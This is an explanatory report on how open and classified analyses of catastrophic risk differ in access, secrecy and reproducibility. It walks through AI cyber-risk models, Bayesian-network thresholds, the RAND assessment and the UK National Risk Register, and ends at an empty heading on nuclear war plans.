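# Open and Classified Analysis of Catastrophic Risk: Access, Secrecy and Reproducibility

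## What is catastrophic-risk analysis, and what makes it open or classified?

Catastrophic-risk analysis is the attempt to estimate how likely a worldwide disaster is, how much harm it would do, and which measures would make it less likely or less deadly. Such disasters include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies such as artificial intelligence. University researchers and think tanks usually publish their analyses. Governments classify some of theirs, which means that only people with a security clearance may read them. An outsider can therefore examine some estimates in full, including the code, but may know only the headline figure from other assessments, or only that they exist.

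### What counts as a catastrophe

A law Congress enacted in December 2022 defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (U.S. Code, 2022). It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events severe enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. The law also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on these risks every ten years.

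Neither definition contains a number, and scholars who need a threshold have picked very different ones. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) defines global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people today, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), so it easily meets the second threshold but falls far short of the first. Two careful estimates of "global catastrophic risk" can therefore differ many times over because they cover different events.

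Many scholars define existential risk more broadly than the statute does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. Under that definition, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers is an existential catastrophe even if millions of people survive it. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, likewise count a global collapse of civilisation alongside extinction. The extinction-only definition also faces a philosophical objection. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Still, the narrow definition is easier to apply, because people can agree more readily on whether a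 species is extinct than on whether it has lost its potential.

The choice also affects the arithmetic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a formula that splits the probability of an existential outcome, E, according to whether a specified catastrophe, C, happens along the way:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The second term covers cases such as a gradual, permanent loss of human control over institutions, with no single disaster. It is almost zero under the statutory definition, since it is hard to picture humanity dying out without a catastrophe, but it could be large under Bostrom's. From here on, existential risk means extinction, as in the statute, unless a named author uses the wider sense.

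### Why such risks need models

Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down by counting past fires, but humanity has never gone extinct, and even lesser global catastrophes have been few. For natural hazards, the past does at least put an upper limit on the risk. One team cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. The researcher Seth Baum cautions that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems of modern civilisation, so their record may be a poor guide to our own risk.

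An upper bound on a risk is also less informative than an estimate, as the physicist Adrian Kent stressed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). Kent examined the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued from the absence of disasters in nature that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over ten years. Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but he argued that anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large. With six billion people alive in 2000, a risk of that size would have meant 120 expected deaths.

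For threats that people have created, the historical record is too short to set even a useful upper limit on their probability. About eighty years have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, the probability of going eighty years without one would still be about 45 per cent (0.99 to the power of 80). The annual chance would have to exceed roughly 3.7 per cent before that probability fell below one in twenty. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have even shorter histories.

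Analysts build risk models, which explicitly turn assumptions and data into estimates of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. They usually break an event that has never happened into steps that somebody knows something about. This works best where most of the inputs can be measured. Astronomers have tracked about 95 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, which allows an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of that size in the coming century. Elsewhere the inputs are largely judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic as high as 1 in 30 this century, while two other specialists cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins thought such an extinction extremely unlikely. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating AI risk, and each estimate reflects one person's view of timelines, technical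 difficulty and governance. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent probability to extinction or something equally bad ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

When the inputs to an analysis are judgements, a reader learns little from the final number without knowing who supplied the judgements and how the analyst combined them.

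### The six components of an analysis

Any analysis of this kind has six components: the question, the structure, the parameters (the numbers the model takes as inputs), the data behind those numbers, the code, and the results. In a crude example with invented figures, an agency wants to estimate the yearly chance that terrorists succeed in an attack with one pathogen. Its analysts draw an event tree, a branching diagram of successive events with a probability on each branch. They assign a probability of 0.2 to some group attempting an attack in a given year, 0.1 to that group obtaining the pathogen, and 0.05 to the release working. Multiplying these gives 0.001, or one chance in a thousand a year.

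| Component | In the example | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Yearly chance of a successful attack with one pathogen | Know what the answer refers to |
| Structure | Three steps, multiplied | Notice a missing step |
| Parameters | 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 | Try other values and see how far the result moves |
| Data | Case files, laboratory results, interviews with specialists | Judge whether the three numbers deserve belief |
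| Code | The spreadsheet that does the multiplying | Find a slip in the calculation |
| Results | One in a thousand a year | Compare the estimate with others, or act on it |

The agency could publish any of these and hold back the rest. It might release the question, the structure and the code with dummy numbers. Anyone could then run the model on their own guesses, but the real parameters and data would stay secret. Or it might announce only the result, "one in a thousand." Many real analyses are open in some components and closed in others. This report calls a risk model or method an open framework if the public may read, run and change its structure, parameters and code.

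The choices interact, though, because whether it is safe to publish one component depends on what else is already public. Suppose the agency publishes the structure, the result and the first two parameters, and withholds only the chance that a release works. A reader can calculate that chance by dividing 0.001 by 0.2 and then by 0.1.

### How classification works

Information is classified when the law restricts it, on national security grounds, to people with a clearance and an official need to know. In the United States, presidents write most of the rules. Lauren Harper writes in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers.

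The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for classification. Only officials with specific authority may make the initial decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of eight subject categories. These cover weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure vulnerabilities, and scientific matters relating to national security, so much catastrophic-risk analysis is eligible. A university's independent model ordinarily is not, even if its contents are alarming, because the government does not own or control it. The university can still restrict the model, meaning that a rule, contract or practice limits access to chosen people. Restricted material in this sense includes classified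 material.

Information is classified as Confidential if its release could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. To read any of it, a person needs a clearance (a favourable ruling on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. An epidemiologist with a Top Secret clearance, for example, has no right to open a bioterrorism assessment unless their official work requires it. Special access programmes further limit who can read information on the most sensitive subjects.

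Part of a document can be classified without the rest. Officials must mark which portions are classified, and where the secret part is small they should, whenever practicable, move it into a classified addendum, leaving a public summary. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if combining them reveals a further connection that itself meets the standard for classification. An analyst who takes every parameter of an attack model from published journals may therefore still end up with a model that the government treats as secret.

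Under the order, officials may not classify information to conceal error, inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to prevent embarrassment, and most secrets should expire after ten or at most twenty-five years. But the order's procedure for challenging a classification is only for authorised holders, who can already see the material. Outsiders may request a declassification review, but usually without knowing what the document contains. There is also no reliable measure of how much is secret. The last government-wide count that Harper found, for 2017, was 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, in which staff carry existing secrets over into new documents. The oversight office then stopped reporting totals because the agencies' data were so poor.

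A large amount of government information is neither classified nor fully open. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. People can handle it without a clearance if they have a lawful government purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the label does not determine whether the public can obtain a document through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The agency has to consider the document's content and the Act's exemptions. In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to loosen that rule. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the proposal would let the Pentagon withhold CUI that was also "national security information" if the defense secretary determined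 in writing that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition urging Congress to refuse. For risk analysis, the proposal could make unclassified models and test results almost as hard to obtain as classified ones.

### Reproducible, replicable and valid

Arguments for openness often conflate reproducibility, replicability and validity. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives standard definitions of the first two. A result is reproducible if others get it again from the same data and code. It is replicable if others studying the same question reach a consistent result with their own data. This report uses "replicable" slightly more broadly, to include consistent results that others reach with their own code or method. A risk model is valid if its estimates match the world.

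In the pathogen example, if a second analyst runs the agency's spreadsheet and also gets one in a thousand, the result is reproducible. Suppose a rival team then interviews its own specialists, draws its own tree, and gets one in 800. The National Academies judge consistency against the uncertainty inherent in the system under study, and with inputs this uncertain, one in 800 surely counts as agreement, so the result is also replicable. But if both teams assumed that a group gives up after one failure, while real groups try again, both estimates are too low and neither model is valid. Waiting for an attack is not a practical way to check, because even if the one-in-a-thousand forecast were correct, there would most likely be no attack for centuries.

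Checking each of the three properties requires different access. Reproducing a result requires the data and code. Replicating it requires only the question and the published answer, so outsiders can sometimes test a secret analysis by building their own. Validity is the hardest to establish, and for rare events the best available evidence usually comes from closely examining the analysis's structure and assumptions.

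How much a hidden flaw can matter is the subject of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert's probability, they argue, is really the probability of the disaster given that the expert's argument is sound, and arguments fail through bad theory, bad modelling or plain miscalculation. Write A for "the argument is sound" and X for the disaster:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

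Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but one in a thousand such calculations is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the calculated figure. For very small probabilities, checking the argument for flaws can therefore matter more than refining the number.

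### What is at stake

The dispute over access is about three issues: dangerous information, unequal access, and whether anyone can check the results. All three apply to one number in the invented model, the 0.05 chance that a release works. Publishing it, with the reasons why most releases fail, might show an attacker which problem to solve. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Withholding the number leaves a city health department, or a foreign government facing the same pathogen, to plan without a figure that cleared officials in Washington have. It also means that if the analysts misplaced a decimal point and the true value is 0.5, only people allowed to see the analysis could notice that the risk is ten times what was reported.

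## How do open risk models work, and what have they estimated?

Anyone who reads an open risk model can change one of its assumptions and see how the result changes. Much recent work on such models concerns AI, partly because regulators have started to ask for it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers of the most capable systems to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reported no consensus on what the phrase should mean. In it, Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared two leading proposals, scenario-based estimation and Bayesian networks. Several of them had helped to build one or the other, so they know the methods well but are not neutral judges.

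### An attack chain with invented numbers

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of cyberattack 10 times a year. To succeed, they must break into a network, take control of its main servers and then encrypt the victim's files. The chances are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, each assuming success at the step before. A successful attack costs $50 million. The expected loss is

10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × $50 million = $20 million a year

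If the criminals use an AI system that raises the chance of the second step from 0.4 to 0.6, the same calculation gives $30 million a year. This is $10 million a year more than without the AI, or 1.5 times the risk.

A reader who thinks 0.6 is too high can put in 0.5 and get $25 million. One who accepts 0.6 but expects AI to also double the number of attempts gets $60 million. One who thinks the $50 million loss is ten times too large gets $2 million without AI and $3 million with it. The ratio is still 1.5, because the size of the loss cancels out. A model of this form can therefore be badly wrong about the total harm and still give a fair estimate of the factor by which AI increases it, as long as the disputed number is the same with and without AI.

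Multiplying the chances gives the wrong answer if the steps are correlated and the analyst ignores the correlation. Suppose the three chances were simple averages over all targets. Against the half of targets with strong defences, the chances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Against the other half, which have weak defences, they are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.35. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so the analyst calculates the same 4 per cent chance of success. But attacks succeed 0.1 per cent of the time against the first group and 19.6 per cent against the second, which averages to almost 10 per cent. The expected loss is therefore about $49 million a year rather than $20 million. The true figure is higher because attackers who get past the first step are mostly facing weakly defended targets, so their later steps are easier than average.

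### Scenario-based estimation

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has built the most detailed public version of this kind of calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

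The team combined types of attacker, target and attack into hundreds of possible scenarios, then cut these to nine with help from cybersecurity specialists. The nine range from an amateur's invoice fraud to a state's theft of missile designs. Each risk model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To model the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, and kept only the tactics that the attack required.

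They first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident reports, police and industry figures, and expert review. For a ransomware gang attacking a small firm, they put the chance of getting in at 60 per cent, then running malicious code at 50 per cent, gaining higher privileges at 70 per cent, moving through the network at 65 per cent and causing the final damage at 80 per cent. Multiplying these gives about an 11 per cent chance that an attack completes all five steps, and only about 30 per cent of victims pay.

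Expert reviewers can catch some errors when they can see a model's parameters. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is limited evidence, since the test involved only one reviewer and three errors.

Estimating how much AI changes each number is harder. The team measured an AI system's ability by its scores on two public tests of hacking skill. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each step of the attack, the team asked specialists to estimate the attacker's chance of success with help from an AI system, assuming a given task was the hardest the system could solve.

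The team used expert elicitation, a structured way to obtain probabilities from specialists when data are missing. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario, which has ten parameters and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

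Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so the team prompted a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A computer simulation then combined the estimates. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges and multiplied them, repeating this many times to produce a distribution of possible yearly losses. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves any general optimism or pessimism in that person's answers. The team also tried to account for correlation between steps by asking for the probability of each step, assuming the previous one had succeeded. That is the right question, but it is hard to answer for a tactic that an attacker may use several times in one attack.

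In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve all the test tasks. The 2025 systems increased expected loss most in the amateur fraud scenario, because they could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

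In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues attributed this both to the simulated experts' expectation that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and to a flaw in the estimates. The ranges for the world without AI often included a small chance of very large values, and the language model tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Suppose a loss is probably $1 million but has a one in ten chance of being $50 million. The average is $5.9 million. If an estimator keeps the best guess of $1 million but leaves out the $50 million possibility, the average falls to about $1 million even though nothing about the attack has changed. The apparent fall in risk may therefore be largely an artefact.

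The team could compare human experts with experts simulated by a language model only in the small-firm ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts alone, so their risk estimates may also be much lower than human experts would give.

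The humans are also an imperfect standard. One, who had apparently overlooked the figure for attackers without AI, gave a figure a third as large for attackers with AI. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

The team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions and acknowledged gaps in their risk models. No data link test scores to success in real attacks. The team also assumed that each step either fully succeeds or fails, that defenders do not improve their defences in response, and that attackers can use the AI system as if it had no safeguards. The last two assumptions probably raise the estimates, while using simulated experts probably lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The team's main argument for publishing anyway is that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

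### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

A regulator may care less about the size of a risk than about whether it exceeds a threshold. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have published thresholds too, but few contain numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds and found that many depended on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". One exception was the threshold set by the company Magic, a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity as its threshold, but later dropped the figure.

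Jackson and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed defining such thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow represents an influence. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks in form, but they mostly run in one direction, from AI ability to expected loss. A fuller network also lets an analyst enter evidence at any node and update the probabilities of every node connected to it.

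A network with two nodes is enough to show this. The first is whether a capable AI system wrote a phishing email, and the second is whether the recipient clicks on the link. In one experiment that the Berkeley team cited, 54 per cent of people clicked when an automated system had researched them and written the message, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Suppose that AI writes three phishing emails in ten. The overall chance of a click is then

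0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.246

or about 25 per cent. If new evidence shows that AI now writes eight in ten, the chance rises to about 46 per cent. A regulator who had set the limit at 40 per cent would know that attackers had passed it. The network also works backwards. With the original figures, if someone has clicked, the chance that AI wrote the email is 0.162 divided by 0.246, or about 66 per cent.

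The choice of 40 per cent was arbitrary, and a better figure cannot be calculated from a network. The Berkeley team acknowledged that society must decide what counts as intolerable. They did not estimate a threshold, but they drew an illustrative network for phishing, with nodes for factors such as the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters, and listed the kinds of evidence that could be used to estimate the probabilities.

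They also conceded that nobody can validate such a network in the usual way, because there is no record of intolerable AI risks to compare it with. They suggested testing it indirectly, by checking whether it covers known attack methods, whether its output agrees with simulated attacks, and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. The inputs may also be unreliable. Security companies' reports, for example, are an important source on phishing, but companies that sell protection have a reason to exaggerate the threat. And because attackers adapt, analysts have to keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers.

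The largest gap is the lack of a standard method for turning an AI system's test results into probabilities. SaferAI's elicitation is one attempt to develop such a method, but its nine experts disagreed widely, which suggests that the task will be difficult.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Both methods begin with scenarios that somebody has already thought of. In probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight, analysts put more effort into finding scenarios. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application of event trees and fault trees, two of the method's main tools. A fault tree works in the opposite direction to an event tree, from a disaster such as damage to the reactor core back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

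Engineers can do this for a reactor because they know its parts and how often each one fails. AI systems have no comparable list of parts, and they can fail in ways their designers did not foresee. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. It proposes that assessors work through a classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what its setting allows it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessors then trace paths forward from each feature to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could cause them.

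This should find dangers that a hand-picked list of nine scenarios would miss, but it may also find too many to analyse. Murray and colleagues called the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of precise figures. For likelihood, they suggest multiplying the chance that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor puts the first between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third between 0.001 and 0.01, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Giving that range is more honest than giving a single number if the assessor really knows so little. But wide bands hide moderate changes. The AI system in the invented attack chain raised the expected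 loss by half, which would often leave the risk in the same band.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses no numbers. It maps six AI risks as flowcharts. One runs from an AI system with weapons-related skills, through the release of a biological or chemical agent, to mass casualties. Readers can point out a missing step or suggest where to intervene, but they cannot tell which of the six risks deserves the most attention.

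### Pooled forecasts

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to ask many people and combine their answers. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. Its 169 participants were specialists in the various risks and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, a gap that months of debate did little to narrow.

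A tournament of this kind can publish its questions, forecasts and arguments, but it has no shared model, because each forecaster may reason differently. Someone who thinks 3 per cent is too high therefore has no agreed parameter to change and can't trace the disagreement to a particular step, as they could in the invented attack chain. Nobody can score the forecasts before 2100 either.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models from 33 developers a question taken word for word from a survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That outcome is broader than existential risk as US law defines it. The question also had no deadline, so the answers are not directly comparable with the tournament's.

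The language models' median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten of them gave figures between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a lower median, 5 per cent, but the middle nine-tenths of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. More expensive models tended to give higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together.

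Kauk concluded that the 241 opinions were unlikely to be independent and might give readers an impression of consensus that human experts do not share. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include reports of the surveys that Kauk used for comparison. Of the explanations the models gave, 18 per cent referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If the models are mostly repeating an average of what people have written, the 241 opinions together may add little to the original surveys.

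Kauk's study is one of the easiest studies of existential risk to check, because Kauk published the prompts, raw replies, data and code. Anyone could repeat it cheaply and would probably get about 10 per cent again, but they would still have no way to tell whether that estimate was right.

### What the public can obtain

These frameworks are all public in some sense, but they differ in which of the six components an outsider can get.

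| Component | SaferAI's cyber models | Berkeley's threshold network | Risk assessment for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | Language-model poll (Kauk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Public | Public, as a sample threshold | Chosen by the user | Public |
| Structure | Public | Illustration only | Public | Public |
| Parameters | Full set without AI published for one scenario as an example | None | Supplied by the user | Public, as each language model's answers |
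| Data | Public sources, with large gaps | Public studies | Supplied by the user | Public |
| Code | Promised at publication | None | Public workbook | Public |
| Results | Public, mainly as multiples of the risk without AI | None | Kept or published by the user | Public |

Only Kauk's study supplies all six, but it has almost no structure to examine. A skilled reader could replicate one of SaferAI's risk models by rebuilding it from the equations and worked detail in the papers. To reproduce the published figures, the reader would need the code, prompts and estimates that the team said it would release separately. The workbook from Wisakanto and colleagues is available to anyone, but a company that uses it to assess its own AI system can keep the completed copy private.

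The data is the hardest part of a risk model to make public. Attackers rarely describe their failures, and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues wrote that much of the information they wanted was not public, and suggested that future work could use more privileged data, as one study had done with incident records from Google's threat intelligence teams. Such records could make the model's parameters more accurate. If the records stayed private, outsiders could still change the parameters and rerun the calculation, but they would have less basis for judging whether the original values were right.

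## What do governments keep secret in their risk assessments, and why?

Governments hold much of the evidence that open models lack, such as intelligence on what hostile groups are planning and inspectors' reports on which power stations are poorly defended. They differ in how much of the resulting analysis they publish. The US government commissioned a public assessment of global catastrophic risk that used no secret material. Britain publishes an edited version of a classified assessment. US nuclear planners have kept most of their damage calculations secret.

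### What Congress asked for and what the public got

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US law that defines existential risk, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to deliver a report every ten years, with the first due by 23 December 2023. The Secretary prepares each report with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and sends it to the House and Senate Armed Services committees, the Senate committee on homeland security, and the House committee on transportation and infrastructure.

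Under the U.S. Code, each report must include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also analyse the most concerning individual threats, with estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible", a condition the law does not attach to the total. The Secretary must forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years and explain what limits the assessment.

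The reporting section does not mention publication or a classified version. The Secretary must coordinate with officials who see much secret material, including the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the FBI. An earlier version of the bill in the U.S. Congress would have created a committee on these risks that included the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The enacted law does not list the Director of National Intelligence as a partner, although the Secretary may add others.

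The department and FEMA asked RAND, a research organisation that runs a centre for the department, to carry out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed "unclassified, nonsensitive literature" on six hazards. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on 31 October 2024, ten months after the report to Congress was due.

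| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide hits roughly every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | About 1 in 15,000 a year | Clear but incomplete geological record | Steady or falling |
| Climate change | Less than 1 per cent for warming of more than 4°C | Robust near-term temperature predictions, weaker for later decades | Rising |
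| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

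The assessment only partly provides the numbers the law required. It gives frequencies for the two natural hazards, and its nuclear chapter collects other people's forecasts, but it has no comparable figures for AI and pandemics. The summary also lacks the combined 30-year estimate, which Congress requested without allowing any exemption.

Willis and colleagues argued that the evidence on very new or poorly understood risks is so sparse that they would have little confidence in a probability from any source, including structured interviews with experts. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead they described how each disaster could unfold and where someone could intervene. These are good reasons to distrust a number, but Congress had asked for expert estimates together with an account of their limits, and a very wide range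 would have met that request. Because RAND gave no figure, critics who think it is too worried about AI, or not worried enough, have no estimate to dispute.

Readers can check the figures that the assessment does contain. RAND's table of nuclear forecasts includes the mathematician Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1 per cent a year for a large-scale war, and a probability of about 54 per cent by 2100. These agree, since a 1 per cent annual risk compounds to about 54 per cent over 77 years. The same table gives Toby Ord's estimate of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over roughly a century as 0.01 per cent, but Ord's book *The Precipice* puts it at about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. The error does not affect RAND's conclusions, but only readers with clearance could have caught it in a classified table.

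The four committees may have received a different assessment from the one RAND published. Willis and colleagues wrote that their work informed FEMA's response to the Act but does not necessarily represent the department's official opinion. The Act neither requires nor forbids a classified annex, and the government could keep an annex's existence secret, so the lack of a public reference to one is only weak evidence that none exists. The Act also requires new annexes to federal disaster plans, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe, and a national exercise to test that strategy. Both were meant to be based on RAND's assessment.

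### Britain's two versions

The British government assesses acute risks mainly through its classified National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 it has also published a National Risk Register for businesses, charities and emergency planners. In 2023 it aligned the register's structure and content with the classified assessment for the first time and used the same method for both (UK Government, 2023). Its policy was to be "transparent by default", and it withheld highly sensitive information in only a small number of cases, for national security or commercial reasons.

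The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register listed 89 threats. Security World Market's *UK to raise security resilience with new National Risk Register* highlighted previously classified entries on undersea communications cables, malicious drones and disruption to energy supplies. The National's *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK* (2023) reported that officials rated the impact of the energy disruption as moderate and its likelihood as between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

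The same edition dropped long-running or "chronic" risks, including climate change and AI, according to *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023). The government now analyses them in a separate public document with a different method. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. The minister replied that the government keeps all risks under review and that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Categorising a risk as chronic affects what the public can learn about it, because chronic risks do not get the likelihood and impact scores that acute ones do.

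Officials now update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, reassessing risks more often, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first public edition to draw on this rolling assessment. The latest edition, published in July 2026, has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score the "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies review the results. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen gets the highest impact score and a likelihood score of 4 out of 5, or between 5 and 25 per cent.

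Likelihood scores cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, so equal scores don't mean equal yearly risk. If the yearly chance is constant, a score of 4 means roughly 1 to 6 per cent a year for a pandemic but 3 to 13 per cent a year for an attack. A business that treats the two scores as equal will underestimate the chance of an attack. Readers can correct for this because the government publishes its scales.

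The evidence behind each score mostly stays in government. Some risks are missing altogether. The 2026 guide acknowledges that "some highly sensitive areas are not published or individually listed" in a discussion of conflict and global instability, so the omissions probably include some war scenarios. These may be among the most important entries for global catastrophic risk. The method also excludes many of the extreme events most relevant to human extinction, and the impact scale stops at "catastrophic" for Britain, which could describe a terrible national emergency or the end of civilisation.

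A published risk register can still be wrong. In the 2017 edition, the UK government assumed that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people in the UK, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. The figure had been public for more than two years before the pandemic, and critics did not get it changed. The official Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended a better approach to risk assessment, and the UK Government (2025) has reported on its changes in response.

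### The fires missing from nuclear war plans

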